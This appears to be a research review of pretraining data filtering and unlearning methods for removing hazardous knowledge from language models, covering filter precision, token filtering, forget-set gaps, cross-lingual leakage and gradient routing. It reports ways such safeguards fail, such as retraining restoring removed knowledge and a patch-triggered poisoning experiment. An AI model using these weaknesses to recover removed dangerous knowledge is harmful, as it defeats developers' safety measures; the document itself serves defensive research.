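*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) says that EleutherAI's classifier has a precision of only 44% at a recall of 98%. The figures are correct, but in the original paper they describe the term list, not the classifier. The strong filter used only that list, so the figures are still a useful guide to what the filter did.

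Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 20,000 are hazardous. With a recall of 98%, the filter finds 19,600 of these and misses 400. With a precision of 44%, those 19,600 are 44% of everything it removes, so the number of harmless documents it removes is

$$\frac{19{,}600}{0.44}-19{,}600 \approx 24{,}900$$

The filter therefore deletes about five harmless documents for every four hazardous ones.

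The real filter probably did worse, because precision depends on how common hazardous documents are. EleutherAI measured the 44% on a labelled test set where about 36% of documents were hazardous. In the invented corpus only 2% are, so for each hazardous document there are many more harmless ones that the filter could remove by mistake.

The term list actually removed 8.42% of web documents, which allows a better estimate. At that rate, it would remove 84,200 documents from the invented corpus, of which at most 20,000 could be hazardous. With 98% recall, the filter would remove 64,600 harmless documents, and its precision would be 23%. If the corpus had only 5,000 hazardous documents, precision would be about 6%.

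Nobody knows the true share of hazardous documents in the real corpus. EleutherAI did not measure the filters' accuracy there because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. One clue is that another version of its filter, which removed a document only if the classifier rated some part of it more than 50% likely to be hazardous, deleted 0.94% of the web documents. If those were exactly the hazardous ones, about nine in ten of the documents that the term list removed were harmless.

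Some of the weak filter's mistakes are easy to recognise. The researchers printed a few randomly chosen documents that it had removed from the final mixture, including a news report about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to stop others from reverse-engineering a piece of software. Both the term list and the classifier had flagged these documents. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably remove many harmless documents and expect that better engineering could reduce the number.

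The 98% recall is also weak evidence about how many hazardous web documents the filter misses. Most of the hazardous documents in the test set were WMDP papers or rewrites of them, so they closely resembled the papers that had supplied the terms. The rest were web documents that Llama had labelled as hazardous, but the researchers had given Llama only documents that the term list had already flagged, so the list could not have missed any of them.

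EleutherAI argues that the filter's recall must have been high enough because the filtered models scored so poorly on WMDP. This is reasonable evidence about the knowledge that WMDP tests, but not about hazards the question writers overlooked.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. EleutherAI made a test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP forget set and gave it to models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but a filtered model with circuit breaking added often failed even though the answer was in the prompt.

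This weakness matters most for a model that can search the web. But EleutherAI points out that anyone who can give a model a search tool could also use the tool themselves, so the model may not add much. That argument is stronger for looking up a fact than for understanding a difficult paper, where a model could be a real help to a beginner.

The same property could even be useful to a company that runs its own model. The company could connect the model to a restricted collection of dual-use papers only when a verified scientist is using it. Li and colleagues had proposed keeping two versions of the model, one for such scientists and one for everyone else, but with this approach one version would be enough.

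### Adding false documents or active suppression

EleutherAI also tried to teach the models false information about the subject, expecting this to work better than leaving a gap in their knowledge. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the WMDP forget papers. One contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other was close to nonsense, with constant references to high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these texts into the last stage of training.

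Adding false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' WMDP scores. Wrong information shouldn't, in theory, teach a model correct answers, but the researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit clues in the test. They also rewrote each document separately, so the errors didn't form a consistent false account that a model could come to believe. An earlier experiment at Anthropic had changed a model's beliefs with invented documents, so the failure may be due more to these particular texts than to the general idea.

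Training against the forget texts seems more promising. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a filtered corpus and periodically used gradient ascent to make them worse at predicting medical text. In a model with a billion weights, this made medical knowledge much harder to train back in than filtering alone did. This approach uses the forget set both to guide the filter and as text to train against.

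### How broad the exclusion should be

It is hard to test how much ordinary text a developer needs to exclude, because nobody has a reliable label for every document. Protein data are easier to sort because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. Researchers can therefore exclude an exact class of proteins and measure the effect on proteins inside and outside that class.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) did this with viruses in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as an ordinary language model learns from words. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and compared four exclusions, each a subset of the one above it in the table.

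| Proteins excluded from training | Sequences removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.878% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants, fungi and related organisms | 130,503 | 0.264% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.113% |

They tested the models on predicting hidden amino acids in proteins absent from the training data. In the models with 650 million weights, the narrowest exclusion raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broadest raised it by 0.161. These models typically gave the correct amino acid about 10% and 15% less probability, respectively, than the unfiltered model did. The broadest exclusion removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and raised the loss about 1.6 times as much.

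On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size, or less than 1% in probability. The broadest exclusion was therefore the most effective and had almost no effect on other proteins. This also held for predicting how mutations affect a protein, at least in the larger models. In the model with 3 billion weights, excluding all viral proteins lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it unchanged for others. On a test of protein structure, the two largest filtered models did slightly better on non-viral proteins than the unfiltered ones.

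The gap widened with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in those trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, the correlation rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. A larger model learns more from the same data, so filtering that data out makes a bigger difference to its performance.

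The narrower exclusions mostly affected the virus families they removed. A 650-million-parameter model trained without proteins from human-infecting viruses did about as well on most other families as one trained with them. With RMU, by contrast, thirty papers could disrupt a model's answers on a whole subject. If filtering text works like filtering proteins, the model will still learn anything the forget set fails to cover.

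The average also hides large differences among the excluded viruses. One family, the one the unfiltered models had learned best, accounted for about 77.5% of the total drop in prediction performance at the largest size. For most other families, the researchers could not be confident that filtering had made mutation predictions worse. Excluding data on a class has little effect if the model would have learned little about it anyway.

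Maiwald and colleagues also found that a modest amount of further training could undo the safeguard by restoring the lost performance. They tested one type of model, with a single training run for each setting. Dangerous and harmless text may also be harder to separate than viral and non-viral proteins, because a paper on vaccines and a paper on a dangerous virus can share most of their vocabulary and much of their science.

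### Facts and behaviour

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering limits harmful capabilities more effectively when it targets broad areas of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. EleutherAI suggests this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove most of the documents that teach them. Rudeness and a willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts, and a model can learn them from many kinds of text.

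To test this, the researchers examined two models that another group had built, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour and was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of such behaviour. The result fits the explanation, though both models were small.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

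A document filter keeps or deletes whole documents. If a 1,000-word article has one 50-word paragraph on how to open a lock without a key, the developer must either discard the other 950 words or train the model on the instructions. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested a more precise alternative, in which a classifier marks the individual tokens that the model should not learn from.

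There is reason to think that short passages matter. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in the English documents it was trained on. A document filter that looked for French texts would have kept those documents.

There are two ways to filter a token. In loss masking, the model still reads the marked token as context for later words but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, but this leaves gaps in the text.

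Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the closely related knowledge to keep. They used an existing tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which respond to medical content. The tool was too slow to run on a whole corpus, so they used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a much faster classifier on those labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

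They then trained models with 521 million weights at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering.

The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not affect scores in unrelated subjects.

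The document classifier performed well, so token filtering's advantage over document filtering seems to come from removing tokens rather than whole documents. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the document classifier scored 0.94 out of 1 on ordinary web documents, while the token classifier scored 0.89 on the harder task of labelling tokens.

When Rathi and Radford changed some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, which removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. A large enough model can still learn much of the harmless subject matter from what remains. This partly supports EleutherAI's decision to remove too much, although the most aggressive filters made models worse at everything.

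One objection to any kind of filtering is that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-weight models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

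They suggest that a model can learn to refuse whatever is unfamiliar. This would work for a subject that is missing entirely but not for finer distinctions. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling two branches of medicine apart, so a developer who wanted different rules for two removed subjects might have trouble.

Like every filter that works by subject, token filtering can also miss text that improves a model's abilities in a subject without being about it. The classifier marks text about medicine, so it could miss a passage on statistics or chemistry that improves the model's medical answers. Rathi and Radford suggest choosing text by its measured influence on the model's abilities instead, but they did not test this.

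### What developers disclose

Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others as evidence that leading developers are increasingly filtering their training data. Outsiders have had little information to judge this work by. EleutherAI wrote in 2025 that several developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the results. Kyle O'Brien, co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has also said that developers of open models publish little about filtering.

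In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models without it. On a test of harmful capabilities, the margin by which accuracy exceeded guessing fell by 33%, while useful abilities stayed intact. For example, if guessing gave 25% and an unfiltered model scored 40%, a filtered model would score 35%. This was a research result, so it doesn't show which filters Anthropic applies to the models it sells.

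A developer's general statement that it filters harmful content may not refer to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" among the model's safety measures, but the steps it describes remove duplicate text, personal data, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. The developer plans to add filters for individual harms in future training.

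Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. These developers can describe what they removed in a sentence because biology already has names for those classes.

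Developers of general language models have a good reason not to publish a list of everything a filter removed, since it would guide people to dangerous material. EleutherAI released its models and code but withheld the documents its filters removed. A developer could still publish the share of documents removed and the filter's estimated precision and recall without revealing any of the text.

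## Hazardous knowledge left outside the forget set

In the lock example, the forget set misses 20 of the 50 articles that explain how to open a lock without a key. A more thorough search might find them, but other gaps would remain even if the developer found every article:

- **Copies and rewordings.** A detective novel describes the same trick, a forum post quotes two sentences of an article, and a hobby site translates the whole article into Portuguese.
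- **Overlooked topics.** The developer thinks of door locks and padlocks but never searches for bicycle locks.
- **Facts that follow from other facts.** The model forgets how to open one brand of padlock. It still knows that another brand sells the same padlock under a different name, and how to open that one.
- **Skills.** A model that understands springs and levers can work out how an unfamiliar lock opens, and it learned about springs and levers from ordinary engineering texts.

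The cybersecurity results showed that skills are the hardest kind of knowledge to represent in a forget set. Researchers have tested the effects of several other gaps, but mostly with images, songs or invented people rather than dangerous knowledge.

### When a developer finds only part of the data

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied unlearning when a developer discovers that someone has tampered with the training data but can identify only some of the altered examples. In one test with image classifiers, they added a small white patch to the corner of 500 images, or 1% of the training data, and gave them all the same label, whatever they showed. A model trained on this data learns to give that label to any image with the patch. In the other test, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar categories, such as cats and dogs. They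 then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the altered images and measured how well the model classified the affected kinds of image afterwards.

In privacy cases, the standard for success is a model retrained without the forget set, but that standard failed here. With the white patch, retraining brought no improvement when the developer had identified less than 80% of the altered images. Even 80% was not enough, because the 100 altered images that remained, 0.2% of the training data, kept the patch working. With the swapped labels, accuracy rose steadily as the developer identified more of the images. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise notes that retraining is the wrong standard when the remaining data still contain some of what the developer wants to remove.

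Only selective synaptic dampening (SSD) worked when given a small share of the altered images. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the other data. With 10% of the altered images, SSD removed the effect of the white patch, but it also lowered accuracy on other pictures by 8.9 percentage points on one dataset and 3.3 on another. It did nothing to correct the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. A few weights mattered far more than the rest to the patch, while the confusion between cats and dogs seemed to involve many weights, none of which stood out as much.

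Dangerous scientific knowledge is probably more like the confusion between cats and dogs, because a model likely uses many of the same weights for it and for ordinary science. The 80% figure, however, doesn't apply to such knowledge, because a white patch is a very simple pattern that a model can learn from a few examples. EleutherAI's filters almost certainly missed some hazardous documents, yet the models trained on the filtered data did badly on the WMDP biology questions.

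In another way, the experiment was easier than the real problem, because Goel and colleagues gave the methods a random, and therefore representative, sample of the altered images. The papers that a group of experts happened to read are not a random sample of a hazard domain and may miss whole topics.

### Does RMU overcome the problem?

Li and colleagues, who include Shashwat Goel, an author of both papers, cite these results and write that RMU overcomes the difficulty. They did not test this directly by giving RMU different shares of the relevant data, but their other results offer some support. RMU lowered the WMDP scores without training on the questions, and it had a similar effect on the biology questions they had withheld. It also did much better than SSD, which left Zephyr-7B scoring 50.2% on WMDP's biology questions and lowered its MMLU score by about 17 points.

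These results show that RMU can work without the test questions, but the biology forget set came from the question writers' own sources, so the results don't show whether RMU can work without the relevant documents.

Pal and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. RMU lowered the biology score as much with 30 papers as with 600, so it evidently doesn't need most of the documents on a subject. But it left Zephyr-7B's chemistry score unchanged, so the forget set does seem to need some documents on each subject to be unlearned.

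Hazardous papers missing from the forget set can also end up in the retain set. If a developer fills the retain set with every document that nobody has labelled hazardous, RMU will train the model to preserve its original activations on the missed papers. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, so a missed paper usually played no part in unlearning.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) used this harder arrangement to test several methods on short stories with a 28-million-weight model. Any forget story without a label counted as a retain story. When every forget story was labeled, RMU reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than any other method did. When some labels were missing, the paper reports that its own method, which changes the model's initial training, did better than the others.

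### How text spreads beyond its main copies

A document can also be hard to find because it isn't about the subject at all. Jha and colleagues measured how often this happens for songs and books, but not for scientific knowledge. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 songs from the American Billboard charts and 50 books.

Researchers searched a collection of training text for strings of at least five words from each work in a set. For the song "Never Gonna Give You Up", the matches covered 94.2% of the lyrics and came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics websites, the song's words appeared in a news report about a flash mob, a review of a sandwich, a file of computer code, and an answer on a programming forum that used them as filler text. A developer who collected only the obvious copies would miss most of these documents. The median work had matches in 119 documents, although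 some five-word matches are coincidences.

Some of the text is older than the work. A song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, and about a fifth of the song's words matched text in a collection that predated the song. Even a complete list of the song's copies would leave out separate copies of the poem.

Jha and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the forget set. Two searched different collections of text with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Another looked for the longest exact matches. The last used the passages from the test itself, without a search. In each case, they unlearned the data with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO.

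A passage counted as extractable if the model, given 100 characters of a work, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100 characters. The table shows changes averaged over six models. The first two results columns show the percentage change in the number of extractable passages, and the last two show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of the forget set | Chosen works | Works to keep | Factual questions about the works | General tests |
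|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, part of the main training text | −21.4% | −23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, later training text | −20.5% | −26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, later training text | −21.6% | −26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| The test passages themselves | −99.4% | −86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

With the search-based forget sets, the models lost only about 21% of the extractable passages from the chosen works, and slightly more from the works they were supposed to keep. Using the test passages as the forget set removed almost all the extractable passages from the chosen works but did far more damage to the models. Accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell by an average of 15.9 points, and by 37.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

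The 21% figure applies only to SimNPO. On three of the models, Jha and colleagues also used the search-based sets with UNDIAL, a method that trains a model to imitate its original predictions with the target words made less likely. This removed at least 84.5% of the extractable passages from the works chosen for unlearning, but also 79.0–86.5% of those from the works meant to be kept. The forget sets also differed in size, so models trained more on some sets than on others.

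RMU did badly with the search-based sets. On the same three models, it removed 33–37% of the extractable passages from the chosen works and lowered general test scores by an average of 12.7 to 20.5 points. With the test passages, it removed 67.5% and lowered general scores by 5.9 points, but the share removed ranged from 24.5% on Qwen3-8B to 98.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. These results are further reason to doubt that RMU overcomes the problem of incomplete data in general.

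### What carries over to scientific knowledge

Scientific findings probably spread at least as widely as song lyrics. A result may appear first in a research paper, then in reviews, textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers. Most of these later versions would be harder to find than a quoted lyric, because each writer explains the result in different words. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of overlap misses paraphrases and translations.

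The damage to other works is also relevant, since songs share stock phrases much as biology papers share terms and concepts. But the percentages don't apply to dangerous knowledge, because Jha and colleagues had to separate one song from thousands of similar ones, while a developer removing a dangerous subject wants the unlearning to spread across that subject.

Unlearning copyrighted text and unlearning dangerous knowledge differ most in what counts as success. After unlearning with the test passages, OLMo-3-7B had lost every extractable passage from the chosen works and 72% of those from the others, but its accuracy on factual questions about songs and books fell by just one point. This is the desired result for copyright, because the model can still discuss a book without reproducing it, but it would be a failure for dangerous knowledge, because a user who wants to know how to open a lock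 doesn't need the original article word for word.

### The same fact in different words

Unlearning one wording of an answer doesn't reliably remove another with a similar meaning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tracked two such wordings of an unsafe answer while unlearning only one of them. It used six copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained in a different sequence. Both wordings became unlikely in two copies, but only the unlearned wording did in the other four. Two developers could therefore get different results from the same forget set because of how they had trained their models earlier.

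Unlearning a fact from questions in one script can leave it accessible in another. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models facts about invented authors and then unlearned them. In one experiment, the forget set had Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. For one question about the kind of books an author wrote, unlearning cut the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When they asked the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The language and the fact were the same, so the model still had the fact but had lost the connection between it and one form of the question.

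Rewording the question had a smaller effect. After unlearning, the correct answer to an English question about an author's name had a probability of 0.827 when the question began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began "What is". Skow and colleagues tried 25 kinds of rewording and found that some consistently left more of the knowledge accessible than others.

### Gaps across languages

Skow and colleagues also ran the largest test so far of whether forgetting spreads between languages, covering 174 combinations of language and script. They taught each model the facts in one of 27 languages, unlearned them in that language, and then tested the model in the others. They scored removal against a model that had never learned the facts. A score of 100% means the correct answers became as unlikely as in that model, and a higher score means they became even less likely.

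The table gives averages for three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the original language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal with only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal with question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
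| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Knowledge left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

RMU removed all of the facts in the original language, but it removed at least 90% of them in only 18% of the other languages. In the worst language, three-quarters of the knowledge remained. Most of the languages where unlearning worked poorly had little text available for training, but Russian and Chinese were also consistently difficult.

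These percentages make the problem look larger than it was in this experiment, because the models had never learned the facts well in other languages. Training raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 in the original language, but by only 0.09 when both the question and the answer were in another language. Real dangerous knowledge could be harder to unlearn, since a model's original training data may cover the same subject in several languages.

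Other studies also found that forgetting spreads unevenly across languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearning in English has limited and inconsistent effects in other languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that, in three model families, forgetting often spreads between closely related languages but can be much weaker between distant languages or different scripts. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), languages with similar grammar affected each other more, and the effect could be stronger in one direction. For example, unlearning in French could affect English more than unlearning in English affected French.

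*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned facts in one language and answered questions about them in another. The models often did better when told to reply in the language they had learned the facts in, which suggests that questions in different languages reach some of the same internal representations. The more this instruction helped for a pair of languages, the more unlearning in one tended to affect the other (correlation 0.50). Unlearning can spread through these shared representations, but some knowledge may still be easier to reach in one language than another.

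Skow and colleagues found that translating the forget set into every language did more damage to the facts the models should keep and to their ability to write in different languages. They therefore looked for a small set of languages that would cover the rest. Using groups of six languages, they unlearned facts in every set of three and tested the other three. The best sets left 14–31% less knowledge than the average set, but between 20% and 46% still remained in the languages outside the forget set.

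### Facts that follow from other facts

A forget set can include a fact in every wording and language and still fail, because a user can work the fact out from others the model retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented family. A model unlearns the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but it retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. In the paper's simplified family tree, these two facts are enough to identify Camila as Wyatt's parent.

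They call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody could deduce it from what remains. They write this condition as

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

where k is the target fact, K is everything the model knew before unlearning, and U is everything it has lost. R is a set of rules for deduction, such as the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child. Ω stands for the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. The condition therefore says that the target is neither among the remaining facts nor deducible from them.

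There may be several ways to meet this condition. In the example, the model could forget either who Wyatt's father is or who Camila's husband is. Wu and colleagues look for the smallest sets of facts whose removal would meet the condition, and score a method by how much of the closest such set it removed. They also measure how many of the other facts the model keeps.

Researchers taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 other facts about 100 invented people, then tried to unlearn 55 of the relationships one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a target relationship alone with little damage. But blocking every deduction of the target could require the model to forget more than ten facts, and no method, on any of the models, removed at least 80% of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80% of the others. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, but when it removed at least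 80% of the necessary facts it kept only 77% of the others, a large loss for removing a single relationship.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for a less damaging way to block deductions. They worked with two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, and with facts about Harry Potter that the models had learned in their original training. For each target fact, they searched for chains of other facts that imply it. Removing any one fact breaks a chain, so they selected a small set of facts, called a minimum cut, that breaks every chain they found. To limit the damage, they favored facts the model was less sure of.

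The table compares three forget sets for 100 target facts, all unlearned using NPO with a retain set. The scores run from 0 to 1. The chain score is 1 if unlearning breaks every chain in the test, and the nearby score is the share of questions about related facts that the model still answers as it did before unlearning.

| Facts in the forget set | Gemma, chains | Gemma, nearby | Qwen, chains | Qwen, nearby |
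|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

Removing every supporting fact broke nearly all the chains but also changed most of Gemma's answers about related facts. When the removal used plain gradient ascent, Gemma could no longer answer questions about related facts or solve reasoning problems. Removing only the minimum cut worked well on Qwen but much less well on Gemma, where many chains survived.

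The cut can break only the chains that the search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, but a separate search of facts extracted from the books found 2,794. On Qwen, the average chain score across five unlearning methods also fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A hazard domain would have far more targets than that.

Unlearning only the targets also weakened some of the chains, so damage to neighbouring facts can help close this kind of gap. On Qwen, four of the five unlearning methods had chain scores of about 0.8 after unlearning only the targets. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which adjusts far fewer weights, no method had a chain score above 0.11.

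Both experiments measure whether the supporting facts survive, not whether the model would combine them. If the model fails to make the deduction, a user could make it instead. This is easy with family relationships but usually harder in science, where a conclusion may also depend on judgement or an experiment. Nobody has a complete set of facts and rules for a hazard domain, so a developer can't check which dangerous conclusions can still be reached. Some of the supporting facts would also be ordinary science, as in Bogen and colleagues' chemistry example, so removing them would cause collateral loss.

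### When a gap matters

A forget set can omit a document and still cover the knowledge in it. Suppose that 15 of the 20 missed lock articles describe the four kinds of lock already in the forget set, and the other five describe two kinds that it doesn't cover at all. The 15 articles would add little to the forget set, so most of the missing knowledge is in the other five.

If the developer deletes the forget set and trains a new model, all 20 articles matter. The missed images mattered in the same way in Goel and colleagues' experiments, where retraining failed. If the developer uses RMU instead, the 15 articles probably matter much less, unless the retain set includes them.

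The five articles on other locks are a problem for both approaches. Unlearning could still remove their content if forgetting spread far enough. Forgetting did spread within a topic in Patil and colleagues' experiments, but not in Kim and colleagues'. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that has forgotten the surrounding topics has also forgotten an overlooked one.

The remaining four kinds of lock don't appear in any of the articles, so searching the collection wouldn't help. A model could still work out how to open them from general knowledge of mechanisms, and a better model would be more likely to succeed.

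A gap in the forget set matters more when the model retains all the knowledge needed to cause harm. It also matters more when that knowledge is hard to find elsewhere, since a user who already has the text can put it in the prompt.

Even a forget set that covered all hazardous knowledge wouldn't guarantee its removal. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found that facts that unlearning seemed to have removed were often still present in the model. Still, for a developer using a method like RMU, the results so far suggest that adding a few texts on an overlooked topic would improve a forget set more than adding hundreds on a topic it already covers.

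## Training methods that tolerate missed documents

When a data filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it like any other text. Developers can make a filter stricter, but in a test, more than half of the documents that EleutherAI's term list flagged were already false positives. Some researchers have therefore looked for training methods that still work when many hazardous documents have no label.

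*Gradient Routing* proposes letting the model learn from hazardous text, but mainly in a part of the network that the developer later deletes. When a model trains on a text, the text's gradient normally changes all the weights. In gradient routing, the developer decides which weights each text may change. The version for removing knowledge has three steps:

1. **Expand.** The developer adds extra neurons, the small computing units inside a layer, to some of the layers.
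2. **Route.** The developer trains the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the labelled hazardous texts, the original neurons in those layers learn much less than usual, so the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** The developer deletes the extra neurons and trains the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

In the paper's short-story experiment, the stories to forget were those that mentioned forests or trees, a fifth of the training data. Gradient routing coped best with missing labels here, and even filtering removed less of the model's ability to predict these stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed.

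### Absorption

An unlabelled story can change every weight in the model, so nothing forces its content into the extra neurons. *Gradient Routing* attributes the result to an effect it calls absorption. In the lock example, 30 of the 50 articles with instructions have labels. Through training on those 30, the extra neurons come to encode how people open locks. When the model then trains on an unlabelled article, those neurons are active and already help to predict the text. This reduces the model's errors, so training tends to change the other weights less. Deleting the extra neurons then removes much of what the model learned from all 50 articles.

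A comparison in the same experiment supports this explanation. Another design had separate modules for labelled and unlabelled text, with only one active at a time. The module for labelled stories therefore couldn't help predict the unlabelled ones, and deleting it failed to remove the target knowledge whenever any labels were missing.

Absorption also seems to work when the labels cover only part of a subject. In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed just 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons damaged the model's predictions of both ordinary web text and papers from the WMDP biology forget set. After brief further training, the model's loss was only 0.03 higher than before the deletion on web text, but still 0.18 higher on the papers. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation reduced the increase on the papers only to 0.17, so the model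 had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of every layer for the dangerous knowledge and sorts the training text into three groups.

| Group | Which texts | Weights used for prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Confidently labelled as hazardous | All | Reserved only |
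| Retain | Confidently labelled as harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | Everything else | All | All |

For a forget text, SGTM calculates the gradient as usual and then sets it to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. For a retain text, it switches the reserved part off so that the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled texts get ordinary training, so the method relies on absorption to concentrate any dangerous knowledge from them in the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

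The earlier method blocked the gradient at the neurons' outputs instead. This disturbed how other weights learned and still let hazardous text change some weights that the developer would keep. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, SGTM removed more of the targeted knowledge than the earlier method and damaged the model less.

### Forgetting Spanish with incomplete labels

To control exactly how many labels were missing, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove something harmless, a model's knowledge of Spanish. They trained the model, which had 64 million weights, on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. The reserved part of each layer was one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 neurons.

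The researchers first put all the Spanish stories in the forget group, then moved a growing share of them, chosen at random, to the unlabelled group. For comparison, they trained filtered models on everything except the labelled Spanish stories.

Filtering stopped working well as soon as it missed a few Spanish stories, while SGTM lost effectiveness much more slowly. The aim was to make the model bad at Spanish, and at every level of missing labels, the SGTM model was worse at it than the filtered one. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained on none. But the SGTM model's English was only about as good as the filtered model's had been after 80% of training.

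Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage, the share of the unlabelled Spanish that the final model had in effect learned from. In one run, the unlabelled group contained 144 million Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

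Leakage for a filtered model is 100% by definition. For the SGTM model with 64 million weights, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

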